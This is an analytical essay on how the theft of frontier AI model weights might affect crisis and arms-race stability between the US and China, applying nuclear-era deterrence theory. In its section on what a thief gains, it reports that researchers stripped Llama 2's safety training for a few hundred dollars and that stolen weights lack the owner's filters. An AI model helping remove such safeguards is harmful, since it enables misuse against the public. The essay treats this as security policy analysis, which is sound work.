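# Crisis stability, arms-race stability and first-mover advantage when frontier AI models are stolen

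## What a thief gets with a stolen model, and why some expect theft to calm the rivalry

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and most of the leading ones are American. Officials in Washington and Beijing treat a lead in AI as a matter of national power. Many writers describe the rivalry as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. In this section, the leader is the state with the most capable AI, and the follower is the rival behind it.

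Part of the leader's advantage is its trained model, which is a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, given enough chips. Theft, or leakage, means that a rival obtains the weights without the developer's consent.

Some people expect the prospect of theft to slow the race to AGI. If the follower will soon copy whatever the leader builds, the winner will have AGI to itself only briefly, so winning is worth less and losing does less harm. Both sides then have less reason to hurry. By the same reasoning, better security has a drawback, because it makes winning more valuable and gives both sides more reason to race.

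The argument appears mostly in short, informal forum posts. In the post *Hot Take*, Peter Jordan compares two extremes. With no security, anyone can steal any model, so training one brings neither profit nor military advantage. AGI would then be built only if some rich group paid for it as philanthropy, so that everyone could have it. With perfect security, whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race is huge. The real world lies in between, and Jordan expects each increase in security to make racing more attractive, because fewer actors can steal the result.

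Jordan also noticed a problem with this argument. If it were right, nobody should put serious money into AGI while states can steal it, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with AGI as its stated goal. He left the puzzle open. He also set aside the misuse of stolen models, and granted that anyone mainly worried about misuse has a much stronger case for security. Based on the evidence, I think much of the answer to the puzzle lies in how much a thief leaves behind.

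### What the copy contains

A frontier model's weights take up little storage relative to what they cost to produce. In the blog post *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, estimates that a model with a trillion weights would fill a few terabytes, which fits on one or two ordinary hard drives. Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and Brundage expected training runs to pass that figure soon, if they hadn't already. At such prices, even a very elaborate theft can be cheaper than training.

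The thief gets all of the model's present abilities. If the original can find unknown flaws in software, so can the copy. The copy also lacks most of the owner's safeguards, because the company screens customers, filters requests and watches for misuse on its own servers. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, sells the same weights as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with broader filters around Fable 5, according to the security blog rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Someone who stole the Fable 5 weights would therefore have Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation because of its skill at hacking.

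Training can also teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Stolen weights retain that training, but a thief can undo it. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research described how his group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was weak by current standards, but the group could do this because it had access to the weights, not because the model was weak.

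A thief could also use a stolen model to help build the next one. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that the main danger lies in models that companies use internally but have not released, because a rival could use them for AI research as well as for weapons and hacking. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code going into its products and that its research was significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. A thief who took such a system could use it much like a research staff, but the thief's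 supply of chips would limit how many copies could run at once.

### What stays with the owner

The follower is weakest in chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images of its cooling units to work out how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They put Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick), with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. If the Colossus figure is held fixed, the interval corresponds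 to a range of about 3% to 12%.

If both sites used all their computing power to run the same model, Colossus 2 could run roughly fourteen copies for every copy at Horinger. The follower's copies would be equally good hackers or researchers, but there would be far fewer of them, and the follower would have less computing power for experiments.

The gap between the two countries' total data-centre capacity is much smaller than the gap between the two sites. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centres of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States by the end of 2026, though many of those buildings hold no AI chips. Chinese firms also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access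 to foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, or about a dozen sites like Horinger. A government might hesitate to load stolen weights onto a foreign company's machines, but it could move ordinary work there and keep its own chips for the stolen model. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, so the follower can't easily close the gap by making its own chips.

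The Cipher Brief piece raises another option for a thief short of chips, which is to use the stolen model to train smaller ones that need fewer chips. This would help with routine work, but less with work for which the thief specifically wanted the large model's extra ability.

The owner also keeps its staff and their methods. Stolen weights don't come with the data, code or years of failed experiments that went into producing them. A thief can run and adjust the model, but may not know how to make a better one. Methods leak too, and Brundage thinks companies will struggle to protect most of them, because an employee can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. But stealing weights and stealing methods are separate thefts, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

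The thief also doesn't get the next version. In February 2026 Anthropic had no better model, released or internal, than Claude Opus 4.6. By July it had Mythos 5, which it judged from its own tests to be a meaningful leap in offensive hacking. A spy who copied Opus 4.6 in February would have had to break in again that summer to keep up.

This partly solves Jordan's puzzle. Investors are paying for chips, customers, staff and a stake in the next model, as well as for a file that someone might steal. It also weakens the simplest version of the argument, because stealing only the file narrows the lead without erasing it.

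### Distillation and open release

Most of the recent accusations against Chinese companies concern distillation, which is often called theft but doesn't involve taking a model's weights. Just Security describes distillation as training a "student" model to reproduce the answers of a "teacher". The technique is ordinary. Google, for example, distils its cheap Gemini Flash models from its own larger ones, as Toner (2026) pointed out in testimony to the US Senate. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model through false accounts and against the competitor's terms.

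In April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of doing this on an industrial scale, according to Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy called the charge "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and it remains disputed. On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

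Even if every allegation is true, distillation gives a follower less than theft would. The student model imitates the teacher's answers and may miss abilities that the answers don't reveal. Brundage had not seen it shown that DeepSeek distilled R1 from one of OpenAI's best models, but he notes that even if it did, R1 still trailed those models on various benchmarks. Distillation also requires that the follower be able to query the model. A leader can prevent this by keeping its best model in-house, but the model could still be stolen.

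In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, modify and run. Chinese companies have done this with several strong models, and GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are among the latest. Everyone gets access at the same time and knows that others have it too, whereas a theft gives the model to one rival, and the owner may not know about it.

### How well the laboratories can keep a state out

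As of late 2026, AI developers probably can't stop a determined state from stealing their models. Anthropic said in its February 2026 Risk Report that its protections aim to stop most attackers, such as criminal gangs and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle weights. According to rud.is, the company's August report added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against these attackers. This is one company's judgment of its competitors, but Anthropic has little to gain from admitting the same about itself. The judgment also fits Ladish's 2024 guess that most laboratories were between levels 2 and 3 on a five-level security scale, where he thought only level 5 would stop a top state.

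Defences make theft slower and riskier. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and it limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. At a hypothetical limit of ten megabits a second, copying out two terabytes would take more than eighteen days, which gives defenders time to notice. Brundage is optimistic because weights are bulky and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly, so a company can tightly restrict access to them and still let people use the model.

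It is unclear whether AI companies will secure their models in time. Anthropic aims to make major improvements to its security by July 2027. In October 2026 it reported building prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, and it plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. Five months earlier it had been sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. According to the August report, as relayed by Rud.is, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison as companies shut out distillers and check their customers more strictly.

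None of the known breaches is a confirmed theft of frontier model weights. In 2023 an intruder in OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed details of its designs, and in 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms got hold of a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, but they did not reach the weights. Jordan's argument depends only on states being able to steal weights and on the racers believing that they can. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak reassurance in any case, as Ladish argues from leaked NSA files that most attacks by states never come to light.

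### Two kinds of stability

Strategists can mean two things by a calmer rivalry. Crisis stability means that neither side, in a crisis, has or sees a reason to attack out of fear that the other is about to. Arms-race stability means that neither side has or sees a reason to build up its forces out of fear of what the other's forces could do. Jordan's argument concerns the reason to build up, but a state with less reason to build up might have more reason to attack, less, or the same. The theft of a frontier model might therefore affect the two kinds of stability differently.

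## Crisis stability: how fear of being struck first can lead to war

Two states that both prefer peace can still end up at war. If each suspects that the other is about to attack, and the side that strikes first will suffer less, either may attack just to avoid being hit first. Strategists call this a pre-emptive attack, and a crisis is stable when the risk of one is low.

American planners worried about this from the first years of the nuclear age, as Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). In 1946 William Borden predicted that each side in an atomic war would target the other's nuclear forces before its cities, because whoever destroyed the other's power to retaliate would win. By 1950 a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff forecast a "tremendous military advantage" for whoever struck first.

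The best-known analysis is by the economist Thomas Schelling in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). He used the example of a householder who finds a burglar downstairs. Both have guns, and neither wants to shoot. But the burglar might shoot because he is afraid of the householder. This gives the householder a reason to shoot first, which gives the burglar more reason to be afraid. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

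### When striking first makes sense

A simple rule captures the choice. Let peace cost a state 0, striking first cost it F, and being struck first cost it S. War is bad either way, but F is smaller than S. Suppose the state puts the chance of an enemy attack at p. If it waits, it pays S if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't, so its expected cost is p × S. If it strikes, it pays F for certain. It therefore does better by striking when p × S is greater than F, or in other words when

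p > F/S.

If S is 100 and F is 60, the threshold is 0.6, so the state attacks once it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60% likely. If F is 95, the threshold is 0.95, and the state holds back unless it is nearly certain that the enemy will attack. This calculation is useful for working out whether a new weapon or policy makes an attack more or less tempting, although nobody knows the true values of F and S and no leader would do the sum in a crisis.

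The first-strike advantage is the difference between S and F, which is 40 in the first example and 5 in the second. Even with an advantage of 40, a state will attack only if it is frightened enough of being struck first.

The rule has no term for a lead in technology, so the theft of an AI model could change the incentive to strike only by changing F, S, p or the payoff the state expects from peace, which the rule sets at zero.

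### Whether fear feeds on itself

Schelling found that fear of attack doesn't compound between two players who calculate correctly. He had tried to model a cycle in which one state fears an attack, its rival notices and becomes more afraid, and each round adds to the next.

In his model, each side has a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking when it shouldn't. The cause might be irrationality, an accident, or the other side misjudging what it wants. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. With these payoffs, a state should attack only if the chance of an irrational attack by the other side is above 0.5.

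Suppose each state has a 0.2 chance of attacking without good reason. Each state's expected payoff is 0.64 if both choose to wait, and 0.4 if it chooses to attack while the other chooses to wait, so both wait. Each can also see that the other has no good reason to attack, so neither has more to fear than the original 0.2 chance. If one state's chance rises to 0.8, the other does better by attacking in self-defence. The erratic state can work this out, so it attacks as well, and war is certain.

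The fear of being feared adds nothing in either case, because either the original danger is large enough to make someone attack or nobody has a reason to. Schelling got the same result when he let the players move in turn, with each turn standing for another round of "he thinks that I think". A small change in the danger can therefore determine whether a state attacks if it carries the state across its threshold, while a much larger change below the threshold leaves both sides waiting.

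Fear compounds if people react to it without calculating. Suppose that each state's chance of attacking is 5%, plus half the chance it sees of the other side attacking. The chances rise from 5% to 7.5%, then to 8.75%, and level off at 10%. If each state instead adds nine tenths of the other's chance, they level off at 50%. If it adds all of the other's chance, they keep climbing until war is certain. The same initial danger can therefore level off at a fairly low risk or rise to certain war, depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Schelling pointed out that a government can behave like a nervous person even if each of its members is calm. If the members have different thresholds for attacking and decide by vote, a rise in the danger makes a majority for war more likely.

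Warning systems can set off a similar spiral. A warning system can miss a real bomber, or it can mistake a seagull for a bomber and lead the state to start a war. With the same equipment, a state can usually reduce one error only by increasing the other. When it grows more afraid of a surprise attack, it has good reason to launch on less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The other side is then in more danger and has reason to lower its own standard of evidence. Schelling's equations have a stable solution only if the product of the two sides' reactions is less than one. Even then, both sides are in more danger than if they had agreed to demand more evidence.

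Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because neither side can see how much evidence the other requires. Schelling instead suggested changes that both sides could observe. Each side could spend more on its warning systems, and the richer side might pay to improve the other's. They could also design forces that were bad at surprise attack.

### Why survivable forces calm a crisis

A second-strike force consists of weapons that would survive an attack and could retaliate. If the enemy has one, striking first does little good, because the enemy would still retaliate. This moves F closer to S. In the earlier example, F might rise from 60 to 95, so the attacker would need to be 95% sure of an enemy attack before striking first made sense.

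In the extreme case, F equals S. *Type 1 Deterrence Failure*, a paper on how the Soviet Union might choose between waiting and striking, considers the view that a major nuclear war would end all life on Earth, whoever started it. For this view, the paper sets the value of peace at 0 and of every kind of war at −100. Striking first then gains nothing, even if the enemy is certain to attack.

The rule also implies that each state is safer if its enemy's weapons can survive an attack, which many people found strange. When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were building invulnerable forces, some senators asked why he didn't want to be able to destroy those forces. He answered that the Soviets would not think of attacking unless they believed they were vulnerable themselves. Schelling recalled the exchange in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's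 edited volume and said the senators accepted the argument.

The United States had taken some time to apply this reasoning to its own forces. In 1957 a government panel, the Gaither Committee, found that American bombers and missiles might not survive a surprise attack. The air force began keeping some bombers in the air at all times. The government also replaced the Atlas and Titan missiles, which could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, with Minuteman missiles in hardened silos and Polaris missiles on submarines.

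A force that can survive a first strike today may be vulnerable once the enemy has more accurate missiles or better ways of finding submarines. *Stability* (1958), a top-secret American paper on safeguards against surprise attack, warned that stability would deteriorate as intercontinental missiles improved, unless both sides improved their bases and other protection to match.

If neither side would ever start a nuclear war, either may feel freer to start a conventional one. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. In the model in Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024), an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly reduces the chance of conventional war. Schelling thought that a government could frighten an opponent into backing down by deliberately letting a confrontation slip partly out of control, which works only if the danger is real.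 A policy that makes a pre-emptive nuclear attack less likely could therefore make other kinds of fighting more likely, and judging whether it makes the world safer requires estimating both effects.

### Stable crises despite a first-strike advantage

The rule p > F/S takes as given p, the chance that the other side will attack. But the other side may also be willing to attack only out of fear. If neither side has any other motive, it isn't obvious why either would begin to fear an attack.

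Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, modeled such crises as games and identified general conditions under which they are completely stable, even though striking first brings an advantage. He concluded that earlier writers had paid too much attention to first-strike advantages, which are only one of several factors that must combine to make a crisis unstable. Schelling's game with turns suggests how a crisis can be stable despite such an advantage. At the last turn, a player who prefers peace has nobody left to fear and doesn't attack. The player before knows this and so has no reason to attack either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn.

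The result depends on how much the players know. According to the survey *International Relations Applications of Game Theory*, Powell's 1989 model assumes complete information, so each side knows what the other can do and how much it values each outcome. In a real crisis, leaders can be badly wrong about both, and they may not be sure that the other side prefers peace.

More players also make stability harder to guarantee. The book chapter *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009) extends the guarantee to any number M of nuclear superpowers, provided that the threshold for a first strike is above (M − 1)/M. With three powers the threshold has to exceed about 0.67, and with five it has to exceed 0.8. A lower threshold doesn't mean that war will follow, because the condition is sufficient for stability but may not be necessary. Still, the result suggests that survivable forces matter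 more when there are more rivals.

### Measuring first-strike stability

First-strike stability is the part of crisis stability that depends on the weapons alone. Cold War analysts worked hard to measure it. They simulated a nuclear exchange, estimated how each side would fare if it struck first or second, and checked whether either would do better by attacking.

One way to get a single number is to work out F/S for each side and multiply the results:

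index = (F/S for state A) × (F/S for state B).

The index that Glenn Kent and David Thaler developed at the RAND Corporation in 1989 divides each side's cost of going first by its cost of going second, then multiplies the two ratios. A value near 1 means neither side gains much by striking first. If both ratios are 0.95, the index is about 0.9, and if both are 0.6, it is 0.36.

Multiplying the ratios can hide one side's greater readiness to attack. If one side's ratio is 0.95 and the other's is 0.4, the index is 0.38, which looks slightly better than the 0.36 for two sides at 0.6. But the side at 0.4 would attack at a lower level of fear than a side at 0.6 would. Schelling's model implies that one state crossing its threshold is enough to bring both into war, so the lower ratio deserves more attention than the product.

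In RAND's *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time. They also found that having fewer weapons would do little to improve stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapons and how a state bases them matter more than the total. For example, suppose that every missile carries ten warheads and that two warheads are enough to destroy a missile in its silo. One missile can then destroy five enemy missiles and their fifty warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker must use two missiles to destroy one. A treaty that cut the number of missiles but left ten warheads on each would therefore not remove the temptation to strike first.

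Missile defences can weaken stability too. A defence that could never stop a full attack might stop the few missiles left after a first strike, which would lower F. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, judged first-strike stability to be robust, but found that a nationwide defence on either side would generally erode it if the defence competed with the other side's missiles. According to *International Relations Applications of Game Theory*, interest in space-based defences led to about three dozen quantitative papers on whether such defences would increase the temptation to strike, but many of the papers' models had fatal inconsistencies because they did not treat the problem as a game.

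Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, describes first-strike stability as necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability. Even a perfect model of the weapons would not capture whether leaders panic, get bad advice or misread a message. Analysts concentrated on silos and missile accuracy partly because those were easier to quantify. Acton also thinks they modeled an unlikely kind of attack, because a state that fears a nuclear strike is more likely to use a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to try to destroy the opponent's whole arsenal. Only Russia has anything near the forces needed to try to destroy the US arsenal.

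*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) also considers how far leaders can control escalation once it begins. Two crises with the same first-strike incentives could be very different if commanders in only one of them might fire without orders.

Acton's use of "necessary" is consistent with Powell's finding that a crisis can be stable even when striking first has an advantage. Acton defines crisis stability in terms of incentives, and an advantage in striking first does not always create an incentive to attack. With F at 60 and S at 100, going first is always an advantage, but there is no incentive to attack until p passes 0.6.

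### How often fear of attack has started a war

Pre-emptive wars are rare. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

Even the First World War is a doubtful example. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a critical essay on Schelling's ideas, points out that most historians now attribute the war to deliberate political choices, rather than to the mobilisation timetables that, in the familiar account, dragged the European powers into a war none of them wanted. The essay also questions what American strategists learned from Pearl Harbor. Japan's choice of target surprised the United States, but the war itself hardly did. The United States had been demanding that Japan give up its holdings in China, and both governments understood that this made war very likely.

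Jervis applies a stricter test in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. He found it hard to name a single war in which both sides, immediately after it started, would have preferred to return to the status quo. Acton notes that fear of a first strike has never led anyone to use nuclear weapons, though it has led states to raise their readiness, as China did in October 1969 when its defence minister thought a Soviet attack was imminent.

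This record is good evidence that fear of attack is not a common cause of war. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous a nuclear crisis would be if one side's forces were vulnerable. Most of the wars since 1816 took place before nuclear weapons existed, and there have been few serious crises between nuclear powers. The superpowers also spent heavily on submarines and hardened silos that made a first strike less attractive. Acton attributes much of the Cold War's crisis stability to survivable forces. If that is right, there were no pre-emptive nuclear attacks partly because the superpowers took the danger seriously.

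### The objection that wars come from politics

In 1988 Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter rejected the idea of strategic stability. They thought it rested on a mistaken belief that countries attack each other mainly because they wrongly expect to be attacked. Wohlstetter's criticism carried some weight, because his work on the vulnerability of American bombers had helped persuade Schelling that the balance was delicate.

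Acton agrees that the main causes of war are political, but replies that supporters of the concept never denied this. They claimed only that, if relations became bad enough for nuclear war to be a real possibility, it would be better if nobody felt pressure to strike first. Jervis illustrates the same point by noting that nobody worried that British forces were vulnerable to an American attack. In terms of the rule, politics mostly determines p, while weapons determine F and S. Britain's p for an American attack is practically zero, so it doesn't matter how low its threshold is.

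This answers the objection as Prowse and Wohlstetter put it, but Jervis concedes a good deal to the critics. He calls the focus on vulnerable weapons excessively mechanistic, and thinks both aggression and long spirals of hostility have caused more wars than crisis instability. He also points out that the usual formula compares striking first with being struck first, but leaves out how well the state expects to do if peace lasts.

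It is easy to add this to the rule. Let peace cost V instead of 0. A state that expects to lose ground in peacetime has a positive V, and a state that is happy with its prospects has a negative one. Waiting now costs p × S + (1 − p) × V, so the state does better by striking when

p > (F − V)/(S − V).

With S at 100, the thresholds are:

| What the state expects from peace | Threshold if F = 60 | Threshold if F = 95 |
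|---|---|---|
| Things go well (V = −50) | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Neither better nor worse (V = 0) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Things go badly (V = 50) | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Pessimism about the future sharply lowers the threshold for attack when striking first has a large advantage. With F at 60, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so a fairly small fear of attack is enough to make striking first the better choice. With F at 95, it falls only to 0.9. At least for the values in the table, survivable forces therefore weaken the incentive to strike first for pessimistic and contented states alike. If V rises above F, the state does better by attacking even when it is sure that the enemy won't, and the attack is then preventive rather than pre-emptive.

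## Arms-race stability: how one build-up provokes another

Two states can get through every crisis without attacking each other and still spend decades building weapons, because each is afraid of what the other is building. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with private life, where someone who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without making the neighbors less safe.

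States have few harmless ways to protect themselves. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that Germany built its fleet against Britain, but adds that the Germans knew the British navy could hold their colonies and trade hostage in any quarrel.

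The strength of the dilemma depends partly on what it costs to offset a rival's weapons. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with 50 cents of defence, and the rival answers with 25 cents, and so on, the responses soon die away. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, each response is larger than the one before. Jervis separates this from the question of whether it is better to attack or to wait with the forces both sides already have. The cost of offsetting weapons mainly affects arms races, while the advantage of attacking mainly affects crises, as in the F/S rule. The two often go together, because a state that gets more for its money from offensive weapons will tend to buy them and may then be tempted to use them first.

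Stability also depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Forts can't be used to invade, so a state that relies on them can protect itself without frightening its neighbours. It is harder to tell whether tanks and mobile guns are meant for attack or defence. In Jervis's scheme, the worst case is when attack has the advantage and states can't tell the two kinds of force apart. He thought Europe before 1914 came close to this, though no period fits it completely.

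### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, turned this process into mathematics. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equations as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how strongly the expense and fatigue of keeping up its own arms restrain it. The terms g and h stand for grievances, which would lead a side to arm even if the other had no arms.

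A build-up settles at a fixed level if the product of the two states' restraints, ab, is greater than the product of their reactions, kl. If kl is greater, arms grow without limit. Take two identical states with a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, both starting with no arms. If k = l = 0.5, each ends up with 20 units. If k = l = 1.2, both keep building indefinitely. The table gives the yearly change for each side when both have the same amount of arms.

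| Arms on each side | Yearly change if k = l = 0.5 | Yearly change if k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 10 | +5 | +12 |
| 20 | 0 | +14 |
| 40 | −10 | +18 |
| 100 | −40 | +30 |

Both pairs begin at the same speed, so an observer in the first year couldn't tell them apart. After twenty years, each state in the second pair would have about 2,700 units, though real states would run out of money or go to war before then.

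Because the condition depends on the product of k and l, one calm state can make up for a nervous one. With a and b at 1, the product has to be less than 1, as in Schelling's model of warning systems. If k is 1.2 and l is 0.5, the product is 0.6 and the build-up settles, at 55 units for the nervous side and 37.5 for the calm one. Adding a third state can make a stable build-up unstable. If k is 0.6 for everyone, any two of the states would settle by themselves, but each of the three now reacts to two rivals, so its total reaction is 1.2 and the build-up grows without limit.

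Goodwill doesn't always help either. If both states have a g of −10, meaning that they are content and would rather disarm, but k and l stay at 1.2, the outcome depends on how many arms they already have. They disarm if each starts with 40 units, but race if each starts with 60. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions (a high g) is really defensiveness (a high k).

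Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from a total of £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He treated the two alliances as identical and predicted that the yearly increase in total spending would rise in a straight line with the total itself. The data fit this prediction almost exactly, and the slope of the line put k about 0.73 above a, well inside the runaway range. But five years of budgets gave him only four data points, so the close fit is weak evidence for the model.

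His equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He didn't believe governments had to behave that way.

### Which build-ups count

The usual definition of arms-race stability is the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. Acton takes this definition from Edward Warner, an American official at the New START arms talks. McDowell's *Stability by Any Other Name* uses it as a baseline for comparing Russian and American policy documents. The definition covers incentives of any kind, so a state that builds missiles for prestige, or to bully a neighbour, makes the relationship unstable just as one that builds them out of fear does.

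Acton would count a build-up as arms-race instability only if it comes from fear that, in a crisis, the opponent would gain a meaningful advantage by using nuclear weapons first. He limits it this way because governments can address that fear by making their forces harder to destroy, which would do nothing about a rival that wants missiles for prestige. His definition is too narrow for AI, since a state might rush to build AI because it fears its rival's abilities, without expecting a nuclear strike. The definition based on fear of what the other side's forces could do lies between his and Warner's.

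The narrow definition leads Acton to claim that crisis instability and arms-race instability are the same thing on different timescales. A state that fears a first strike may attack first in a crisis, or build up its forces if it has more time.

| Time available | Possible response | Acton's example |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to days | Use nuclear weapons | No actual case, but Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack |
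| Hours to days | Put forces on alert | The US alert at five bomber bases in August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually near the East Coast |
| Months to years | Move existing weapons | The Soviet deployment of missiles to Cuba in 1962 |
| Years | Build new weapons | Missiles on trucks and submarines |

Before 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been content with a small long-range force. Early that year he learned that the United States had studied a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. Partly because he feared such a strike, he sent existing Soviet medium-range missiles to Cuba, which caused a worse crisis than the one over Berlin. He also approved a large build-up of long-range missiles, which took years.

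Mobile missiles are Acton's example of the slowest response. Every nuclear-armed state has missiles on trucks, submarines, or both. These missiles are generally less accurate and carry less than those in fixed silos, so states presumably want them mainly because they are hard for an enemy to find.

Acton makes a good case that the same fear can cause both crisis instability and arms-race instability. But a state's response to that fear may make the next crisis safer or more dangerous, so the two don't necessarily rise and fall together.

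### Build-ups that calm crises and cuts that don't

The Polaris submarines are the clearest case of a build-up that improved crisis stability. The United States built them largely out of fear of a surprise attack, so they count as a product of arms-race instability even under Acton's narrow definition. But Schelling recalled in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume that strategists at the time believed the Soviet Union could not find or target the submarines. A Soviet first strike would therefore have gained little.

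Jervis thought that submarines could slow the race as well. One side's land-based missiles can destroy the other's, so neither side can ignore what the other builds. The submarine missiles of the 1970s probably weren't accurate enough to hit many military targets, and they were poor weapons against other submarines. If both sides relied on them, each could build as many as it needed to deter the other, regardless of how many the other had. In Richardson's equations, k and l would fall close to zero.

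In practice they couldn't fall all the way. A navy that protects merchant ships has to hunt enemy submarines, and the same skills threaten the enemy's missile submarines. Governments may also treat the number of missiles as a sign of resolve and want to match a rival even when their own force is safe. Towards the end of the Cold War, submarine-launched missiles also became accurate enough to threaten the other side's land-based forces.

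Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, modeled a missile war between two nuclear states and found that an arms race can lead to peace and a disarming race to war. *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* explains their argument in terms of two thresholds for the losses a state would suffer in a war. A state won't start a war if its losses would exceed the upper threshold, but it still considers war an option if they would fall below the lower one. Between the two thresholds, deterrence is unreliable.

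Suppose two rival governments would each consider starting a war that brought fewer than 50 warheads down on their own country, but would never start one that brought 200 or more. Each missile carries one warhead, and half of each side's missiles would survive a first strike. With 60 missiles each, only 30 would survive to retaliate, so either side might attack. With 200 each, 100 would survive, which is between the two thresholds, so an attack is harder to rule in or out. With 600 each, 300 would survive and neither side would attack. In this example, an arms race from 60 to 600 missiles each makes both sides safer, and deep cuts would make an attack more likely again, even if both sides cut equally.

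The same numbers show why quality can matter more than quantity. If better accuracy cut the share of missiles that survived an attack from a half to a fifth, a force of 600 would have only 120 left and deterrence would be doubtful again, but a force of 1,200 would have 240 left and would still deter. Intriligator and Brito concluded that the superpowers' race for numbers in the 1960s and 1970s had reduced the chance of war and protected both sides against such improvements, while a race for quality could make crises less stable.

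These conclusions depend on assumptions about when a state would attack and what a nuclear war would be like, which Mayer (1986) questioned in *Arms Races and War Initiation*. In most of the alternative models he built, an arms race was unlikely to produce a stable peace. He agreed that near-complete disarmament is dangerous if safety depends on being able to retaliate. But his models mostly implied that mutual cuts to a moderate level would not make war more likely and might make it less likely. The case against very deep cuts is therefore stronger than the case for building more, since Mayer accepts it too.

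Missiles with several warheads that could be aimed at separate targets weakened both crisis stability and arms-race stability. One such missile can destroy several others in their silos, which makes a first strike tempting and gives the other side a strong reason to respond to every new missile. Jervis warned that if both superpowers relied on such missiles in silos, they could recreate the worst case in his scheme. Many analysts were happy with missiles that carried several warheads but could not aim them separately, because these helped a retaliating state get past a city's defences and were less useful for destroying silos.

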